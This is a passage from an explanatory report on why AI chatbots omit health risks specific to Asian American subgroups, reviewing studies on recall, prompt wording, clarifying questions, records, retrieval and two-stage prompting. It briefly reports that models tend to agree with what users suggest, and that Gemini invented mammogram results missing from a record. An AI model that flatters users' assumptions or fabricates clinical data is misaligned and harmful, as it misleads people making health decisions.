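Small subgroups are still at a disadvantage because training averages the penalty over all the text. If one passage in 100,000 is about Korean Americans, the extra penalty of about 0.14 on those passages raises the overall average by about 0.0000014. Training therefore does very little to teach the model how a small subgroup differs from the broad category, just as a small subgroup barely changes the category's disease rate.

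A later stage of training may narrow the answers further. Developers adjust chatbots to give answers that people rate more highly. Wang and colleagues think this is probably why the two GPT models' answers varied so little, but they did not test that explanation.

This study is only loosely related to disease lists. Its most specific ethnic category was again "Asian". Variety is also more desirable in a survey of opinions than in health advice, where a good answer for a Korean American would mention stomach cancer every time. GPT-3.5 also used more distinct headings in its answers about Hmong Americans than in those about Asian Americans, so repetitiveness cannot fully explain the missing cancers.

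### Simulated patients compared with survey data

Another possible cause is that models misjudge how common health problems are in different groups. In an April 2026 audit, *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough had four inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7) fill in mental health questionnaires as imagined patients from 120 groups defined by race, gender identity, income and relationship status. With two ways of describing each patient and 30 repeats, the audit collected 28,800 responses.

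Keough compared the simulated patients' depression scores, which run from 0 to 24, with those in a national health survey. The simulated averages were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high, depending on the group. A score of 10 is a common threshold for considering treatment. Among simulated patients who were not transgender, 18.2% reached it, compared with 7.5% of adults in the survey. The survey had no figures for transgender people.

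The differences between groups changed, so the models did not add the same number of points to every patient.

| Difference in average depression score | National survey | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | +0.33 | −0.13 |
| Hispanic minus White | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| Asian minus White | −0.76 | −1.07 |

Neither of the first two differences is distinguishable from zero in the simulated results. The gap between Asian and White patients grew, though chance could explain the increase. Pooling the models also hides disagreement between them. Two models gave Black patients higher average scores than White patients, as in the survey, and two gave Black patients lower average scores.

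These errors would be hard to notice from a single simulated patient. Among patients with high scores, only 2.7% had a combination of symptoms that broke a basic diagnostic rule. Like the items in a list of four true health risks, each response can look reasonable even when the overall pattern is wrong.

Part of the gap in average scores comes from the age of the survey data, which ended in 2018. Using data from 2021–2023 shrinks the gap by roughly one point, but the simulated scores remain too high for every group. The audit is about depression and has a single "Asian" category, so it gives no direct evidence on cancer in subgroups, but it suggests that a model's output about how groups differ can be unreliable even when the prompt names the group.

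In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models did poorly overall at reproducing real distributions from ten US datasets, including national surveys of diabetes and blood pressure. For example, they asked models whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, then compared the mix of "yes" and "no" answers, or the probabilities the model gave to each, with survey results. A poor score on a question like this doesn't prove that the model lacks the figure, because a model could have learned that a minority of 16-year-olds have used marijuana and still answer "no" every time as the best guess about one person.

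### Not knowing and not saying

An answer that leaves out stomach cancer could come from a model that never learned about the risk to Korean Americans, or from one that would state the risk correctly in response to some other reasonable prompt.

Large recent models seem to fail more often at recalling facts they have stored than at storing them, at least for facts in Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to where the fact appeared and having it fill in the rest. They tested recall by asking ordinary questions without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when answering immediately.

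Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. It could immediately recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. When models could reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts they had missed at first.

Models also did worse when a question gave the item that came second in the original text and asked for the one that came first. This didn't happen when they could pick the answer from a list. The order could matter for health questions because research often names the disease first, as in the title *Cervical Cancer Among Hmong Women in California*. A Hmong woman who asks about her risks gives the group, and the model has to produce the disease.

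Calderon and colleagues used questions with one correct answer, whereas a list of health risks has many correct entries. A model could recall stomach cancer but leave it out because diabetes and heart disease affect more people. The omission would then come from how the model selects items for the list.

#### A test that could tell them apart

Researchers could ask a model two questions, each in a new conversation so that one answer does not influence the other, and with web search turned off:

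1. "Is stomach cancer more common, less common or about equally common among Korean Americans compared with White Americans?"
2. "What health problems should I worry about as a Korean American?"

Tests of whether models favour general answers would repeat each question many times, because models can give contradictory answers and one correct direct answer proves little. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) describes a model that gave conflicting statements about whether diabetes is more common among White Americans or among Black and Hispanic Americans.

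| | Open answers usually mention stomach cancer | Open answers usually leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers usually right | The model knows and says it | The model knows but does not say it |
| Direct answers usually wrong | The model may be listing cancers without regard to the group | The model probably does not know |

If a model answered the direct question correctly 95 times in 100 but mentioned stomach cancer in only 10 of 100 open answers, lack of knowledge could not explain most of the omissions.

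The direct question also needs a control, because a model might call any disease it is asked about "more common". One such control is to ask about groups in which registries show no raised rate of the disease.

A third question, "Which cancers are unusually common among Korean Americans?", would help show why the model omits stomach cancer, because it is about group differences but doesn't name the disease. If the model answers it correctly but still leaves stomach cancer off the open list, it can recall the fact and is probably failing to select it. If the model answers correctly only when the question names stomach cancer, it is more likely failing to recall the fact.

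A right answer to a direct question is better evidence that a model knows a fact than a wrong answer is that it doesn't. *Inside-Out* (2025) found that a model sometimes rated the correct answer above every wrong one but never produced it in 1,000 attempts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives the model only the first word or word piece of the answer and tests whether it can complete the rest. Similar checks could show whether a model that gets the direct question wrong has still learned something about a subgroup's disease risk.

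Nobody appears to have run this test on the Asian American cancers, so it is unknown whether GPT-3.5 would have named the risks it left out if asked about them directly. If a model already answers the direct question correctly, developers would gain little by adding training text about Korean Americans. If it does not, better training data or a web search could supply the missing fact.

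## What changes when the prompt changes

If a model has learned that stomach cancer is more common among Korean Americans but leaves it off a general list of risks, it may mention the disease when given a different prompt. Users can add detail or reword the question, and developers can add a system prompt (instructions the user never sees), a medical record or passages from other documents. Researchers have tested most of these changes on health questions, but mainly to see whether answers improve in general. The exception is the GPT-3.5 study, which looked for diseases specific to Asian American subgroups.

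### Naming the subgroup

Users can name the subgroup by adding a word or two to the prompt. In the GPT-3.5 study, the answers then included some subgroup-specific conditions that had been missing, such as trauma for Hmong Americans, but still did not give the missing cancers their own headings. Naming a subgroup can also elicit false claims, such as the outdated lung-capacity figures in GPT-4's answers about Black patients.

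Disaggregated prompting also helps only people who think to do it. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 11,000 English-language health conversations from two public collections of chatbot logs. The 25,000 user messages averaged 24 tokens, or roughly 18 words, and 55% of the conversations had only one user message. Based on Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels for the purpose of each message, users asked for information almost four times as often as they did anything else, such as describing their own situation.

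Some users gave an important detail only later. One asked how to lower a lab result, then mentioned that a doctor had already called it genetic and said nothing could be done. Paruchuri and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Their labels cover medical history, family history, medications and other context such as recent travel, but not ethnicity, so it is unknown how many users named their group. Searching the messages for words such as "Hmong" and "Korean" would give a first estimate. That estimate might be too low for private chats, because people may hold back personal details when they know others will read the log.

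Web searches leave even less room for such details. The search queries in the health-records study by Sayres and colleagues averaged seven words, and one was "Is snoring unhealthy?"

A user could instead name the disease and ask, "Should I worry about stomach cancer as a Korean American?" This works only for someone who already suspects the answer, and models tend to agree with what a user seems to believe. Paruchuri and colleagues found that about 23% of messages asking for treatment advice suggested a particular treatment. In a sample of 75 such messages, two clinicians agreed that 18 suggested something inappropriate. Asking which diseases are more common avoids suggesting an answer.

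### Plain wording and missing detail

Someone who names her subgroup may still get a less informative answer because of how she words the rest of her question. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, tested the effect of wording with 60 low-risk health questions, such as who can get the HPV vaccine and how it works. They wrote each question in English and Chinese, in formal and colloquial styles, and in wording that reflected high or low health literacy (familiarity with medical terms). One English version used the term "9-valent human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine", while a low-literacy version used "9-type HPV shot".

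These choices give eight versions of each question. The researchers put each version into three formats, including one with a polite opening. They also used three framings, which either added nothing, cited a medical authority, or had the user acknowledge that the model was not a doctor. For 60 questions, this produced 60 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 4,320 prompts.

Five models answered every prompt at a temperature of 0. GPT-5.4-mini then scored the answers for information loss from 1 to 5, where 1 is best. An answer scored worse if it left out something a person would need to judge the situation, such as a threshold, a time limit or a next step. Using plain language did not worsen the score.

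In formal English, low-literacy wording raised the information-loss score by 0.08 to 0.15, depending on the model. The models almost never avoided the question, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. These results strongly suggest that the answers differed mainly in what they left out, although a sample of that size cannot rule out an error rate of about 1%. For example, one GPT-5.4 answer to a low-literacy question about the glycaemic index, which measures how quickly a food raises blood sugar, omitted the cut-off of 55.

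Low-literacy wording has a small average effect, but the effect is larger in some cases. Across matched pairs of high- and low-literacy questions, the answer to the low-literacy question scored at least one point worse in 17–26% of pairs, depending on the model, and at least two points worse in 1–3%. The average worsening was smaller than these figures alone would produce, so the low-literacy question must have received the better answer in some other pairs. The choice of model mattered more than the wording. Llama 3.3 scored about 0.65 points worse than GPT-5.4, more than five times the average effect of low-literacy wording.

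The AI judge gave the same information-loss score as a human in 82% of the 230 checked answers and was never more than one point away. Random mistakes would largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but if the judge sometimes mistook plain language for missing content, that could explain part of a difference this small.

Xu and colleagues also compared the models' experimental results with the models' answers to 300 real posts from Reddit and RedNote, a Chinese social media site. Models that lost more information in the experiment tended to lose more on the posts. The comparison had only ten data points, one for each model in each language, so it offers modest support.

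Citing an authority did not help. In English, it raised the score by 0.12, and acknowledging that the model was not a doctor raised it by 0.06. Both effects were close to zero in Chinese. Four of the five models answered the same question more fully in Chinese than in English. The exception was Llama, which gave fuller answers in English.

#### An instruction to keep the medical content

The researchers then added a system prompt of several hundred words, instructing the models to adapt their language to the user without leaving out medical facts, risks or next steps. The table shows average information loss across all 4,320 prompts.

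| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.32 | 2.14 | −8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.25 | 2.12 | −6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.95 | 2.88 | −2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.30 | 2.27 | −1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.16 | 2.21 | +3% |

The best possible score is 1, so Claude's improvement closed about 14% of the gap between its average and a perfect score. These averages combine all the phrasings, so they do not show whether answers to low-literacy questions improved more than answers to the others.

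DeepSeek's answers got worse in 892 cases and better in 683. With the instruction, some answers gained general next steps but lost a threshold or an explanation. The instruction also told models not to give comprehensive lists of causes for simple, low-risk questions. A developer who wanted a model to mention subgroup-specific diseases would need to check that limit, because "What health problems should I worry about?" is a simple question that calls for a list.

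MIRA's prompt instruction modestly improved most models' answers overall. But MIRA varied language and phrasing, not ethnicity, so it doesn't show whether the instruction gets models to mention subgroup-specific diseases they would otherwise leave out. The instruction needs no personal information, so it doesn't reduce users' privacy. Its central rule is that differences in how people express themselves should not change the medical content. That rule is right for wording, but it would be wrong to apply it to ancestry, which can affect disease risk.

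### Systems that ask before they answer

A chatbot can also ask for the details a user leaves out. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) developed the Wayfinding AI, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that asks users about their circumstances. In the main test, 130 US adults discussed their own health questions with both this version and the ordinary one, in random order. The first reply contained a specific clarifying question in 88% of conversations with the Wayfinding AI and 8% with the ordinary model.

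Participants were more satisfied with the Wayfinding AI than with the other system on five of six measures, including helpfulness and how well the answers fitted their situation. In a direct comparison, they again preferred it on those two measures but had no clear preference for which system to use next time.

These ratings measure satisfaction, which is weak evidence that an answer is complete. About 8% of the participants (roughly ten people) were Asian, and the study did not test whether the answers covered subgroup-specific diseases.

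The extra questions lengthened conversations about the cause of a symptom, which averaged 5.0 turns compared with 3.3. Conversations on other subjects did not differ significantly in length. Someone who asks which diseases to worry about has no symptom to explain, so a useful system would need to ask about things such as family origin, birthplace and past tests instead.

People also have to notice the AI's questions. In an earlier study round, only one of ten participants answered them directly, partly because the questions were easy to miss in long replies. For the main test, the researchers moved the answer into a separate column, leaving only the questions in the conversation. The ordinary model's replies still appeared in a single column, so the layout may account for some of the Wayfinding AI's higher ratings.

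#### Choosing questions from a knowledge graph

Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, used a separate program to choose the questions. It relies on a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts such as which symptoms occur with which diseases. The program works in four steps:

1. It finds the diseases that fit what the user has said.
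2. It picks a yes-or-no question that would help to separate them.
3. It removes the diseases that do not fit the user's reply, then asks another question if necessary.
4. It passes the original question and the new information to a language model, which writes the answer.

Five yes-or-no replies can distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 possibilities, so the program has to choose its questions well.

The researchers tested the program with five language models on 1,034 cases based on artificial patient records. They withheld some of each patient's symptoms, which it could learn only by asking.

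| | Correct broad category | Correct exact diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer or reworded question | 75–84% | 1–11% |
| Up to five questions first | 89–91% | 58–71% |

The models could usually identify the general type of disease without asking anything, but they needed more information to name the exact one. Rewording the user's question made little difference because it could not supply a missing symptom. The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the program gave the models facts they could not otherwise learn. The cases were also so repetitive that always answering "viral sinusitis" would have been right 29% of the time.

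In a second test, the models judged whether a food was safe for a patient. This test is more informative about the knowledge graph itself because the direct prompts already included the patient's health condition. Using the program still raised accuracy by 0.8 to 10.5 percentage points over a direct answer. The program asked six questions on average and as many as eleven, which some people may not tolerate.

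The simulated patients always gave correct answers. With real people, one mistaken "no" could rule out the right diagnosis. The tests did not cover ethnic subgroups, and Abbasian and colleagues caution that they have not shown the system to be fair across patient groups.

The method could suit subgroup risks if someone added them to the graph. If the graph doesn't link Korean ancestry to stomach cancer, the program would never suggest that disease because of a user's ancestry. Developers could add the link from registry data, and outside experts could check it much more easily than what a language model has learned. The system would have to ask about ancestry, which raises a privacy concern, but it could limit this by explaining why it is asking and letting the user skip the question.

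### Answers that use health records

A medical record can provide many of these details at once. In the health-records study by Sayres and colleagues, clinicians rated the overall helpfulness of Gemini's answers on a scale from −1 to 1. The average rating was 0.13 with no record, 0.53 with a short summary and 0.49 with the full record. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

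The short summaries averaged 269 words, and the full records nearly 13,000. This matters for privacy because a person may get most of the benefit by sharing their age, sex, race, diagnoses and medications instead of years of clinical notes. In a survey that Sayres and colleagues cite, 41% of people who had used a language model for health questions said they had uploaded personal medical information.

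The results do not show that patient records help a model find subgroup diseases. Only 47 of the 1,945 records belonged to Asian patients, and several published sample summaries list the patient's race as "not specified". If a hospital lists a Hmong patient only as "Asian", adding her record gives the model no more information about her subgroup than the broad label would.

Records also mainly cover illnesses a person has already had, while a list of risks should include diseases they may never have had. When someone asked how to treat skin redness, Gemini's answer included only causes related to conditions in the person's record, and clinicians judged it potentially harmful. Similarly, a Korean American with a long history of high blood pressure could get a detailed answer about blood pressure that leaves out stomach cancer.

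More information can also lead to new mistakes. An AI judge found errors about the timing of events in 2.8% of answers based on short summaries and 5.7% of those based on full records. In one case, though, a user asked about mammogram results that were not in the short summary, and Gemini invented them.

A model then revised every answer that the judge flagged, which removed 98% of the timing errors. The same judge checked the revisions, so clinicians might find more errors remaining.

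### Answers that use retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. These passages could supply a disease rate the model never learned, but only if the collection includes a document about the subgroup and the search finds it.

Open questions make the right document harder to find. Someone who asks what to worry about does not mention cervical cancer, so the software has to search using only the name of the group. A search for "Asian American women" might return the combined rate, which hides the higher rate among Hmong women. Developers could have the software search separately for each major disease in the named subgroup, though this would take longer and use more computing power.

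To test whether retrieval recovers an omitted disease such as cervical cancer, researchers could ask a model for a general list of health risks, with and without retrieval, and count how often the disease appears. A chatbot that answers only questions about cervical cancer would be a poor test, because its subject already determines which disease the model discusses.

### Deciding first whether the group matters

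Even with the right facts in the prompt, a model may treat everyone the same. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can often recognize relevant differences between groups but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier answer. To counter this, the researchers have the model first decide whether group membership matters in the situation, then answer the original question.

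In tests of ten models on the four value-based parts of the difference-awareness benchmark, two-stage prompting had the highest difference-awareness score of five methods in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question type. The other four methods included a prompt with two worked examples from the same part of the benchmark.

The table shows averages for the ten models, calculated from the published scores. Accuracy covers all the questions, including those where the models should treat the groups equally.

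| Type of question | Difference awareness: direct | Difference awareness: two-stage | Accuracy: direct | Accuracy: two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33% | 52% | 29% | 40% |
| Offensive statements | 24% | 53% | 60% | 72% |
| Help for underrepresented groups | 57% | 85% | 55% | 55% |
| Cultural appropriation | 43% | 54% | 65% | 64% |

For the first two types of question, the models became more accurate overall. For the other two, they recognized more real differences but also reported more that did not exist. On questions about help for underrepresented groups, the models' accuracy fell from about 53% to 25% when the right answer was to treat groups equally.

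The first stage was the main problem for those questions. Half of them called for equal treatment, but five of the ten models decided that group membership mattered in all of them. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct first-stage decisions, average accuracy rose from 55% to 77%. Supplying them made much less difference on the questions about harmful assumptions and offensive statements.

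The same weakness could lead a health chatbot to describe every disease as a special risk for whichever group the user named. Using registry data for the first stage, instead of the model's own judgement, might prevent some of these errors. The researchers did not test this because they left out the benchmark's factual questions. Their results therefore show that two-stage prompting can make models attend more to group differences, but not that it recovers missing diseases. Two-stage prompting also requires an extra step for every question.

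Asking a model to reconsider can make its answers worse. On questions about help for underrepresented groups, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 76.8% for difference awareness when it answered once. After an instruction to avoid bias and stereotypes, its second answers scored 4.8%. When the researchers repeated the question without that instruction, the score was almost as low, at 6.4%. The model may have changed its answers because the repetition implied that the first ones were wrong. A user who wants to compare two versions of a health question is therefore better off starting a new conversation for each.

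### A sample prompt

The prompt below combines several of these ideas. It is untested, and its example is a Korean American man who has no symptoms.

> I am a 45-year-old Korean American man, born in South Korea, and I have no symptoms. First, list any diseases that are clearly more common among Korean Americans than among White Americans or Asian Americans overall. Use figures for people living in the United States, and give the years they cover. If you can't find good figures, say so. Then list the health problems I should pay most attention to, including common ones. Name each disease, not just its general type, and tell me roughly how common it is and what I can do about it now. Don't assume anything about my diet, income or habits. If one or two more facts about me would change your advice, ask for them at the end.

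The opening gives the details most likely to change the answer. Age and sex affect which screening tests apply, and birthplace may affect the risk of stomach cancer. The man does not need to give his name, exact date of birth or medical record. "I have no symptoms" shows that he is asking about prevention, not a diagnosis.

The second paragraph adapts the two-stage method. It puts the question about differences between groups before the request for advice, so that common diseases do not displace less common ones. It does not mention stomach cancer, because the man may not know about it and because naming it could lead the model to agree with the suggestion. Naming two comparison groups makes "more common" easier to check, since a disease could be more common among Korean Americans than among White Americans at a rate that is not unusual for Asian Americans.

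Asking for US figures is meant to keep out risks that mainly affect people living in Korea. Asking for the years should show whether the data is old, and letting the model say it found no good figures may make it less likely to invent them. These requests help most when the chatbot can search the web. Without a search, it may still give a convincing but false number, so the man should check any figure that would affect a decision.

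The third paragraph brings back common conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, which a list of group differences could leave out. The prompt asks for each disease by name because GPT-3.5 tended to use headings such as "cancer". Asking how common each disease is should stop a large ratio from making a rare disease sound likely. Asking what to do now should favour risks he can act on, for example by asking a doctor about an *H. pylori* test.

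The last paragraph is meant to limit stereotypes. Without it, the answer might be written as if he eats a lot of salted food or has trouble paying for care. It also allows a limited number of follow-up questions, placed where he is likely to see them.

The prompt is more than 100 words long, and few people would write it themselves. A developer could put most of it in a system prompt, so that users only have to give their personal details. The answer would probably be longer too, and users can overlook the disease that the prompt was meant to bring out when the answer is long.

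Researchers could test the longer prompt against a short version that gives the same personal details and asks only what to worry about. If the answers to both mention stomach cancer equally often, the extra instructions are unnecessary. They could also remove one part of the longer prompt at a time to find out which parts help.
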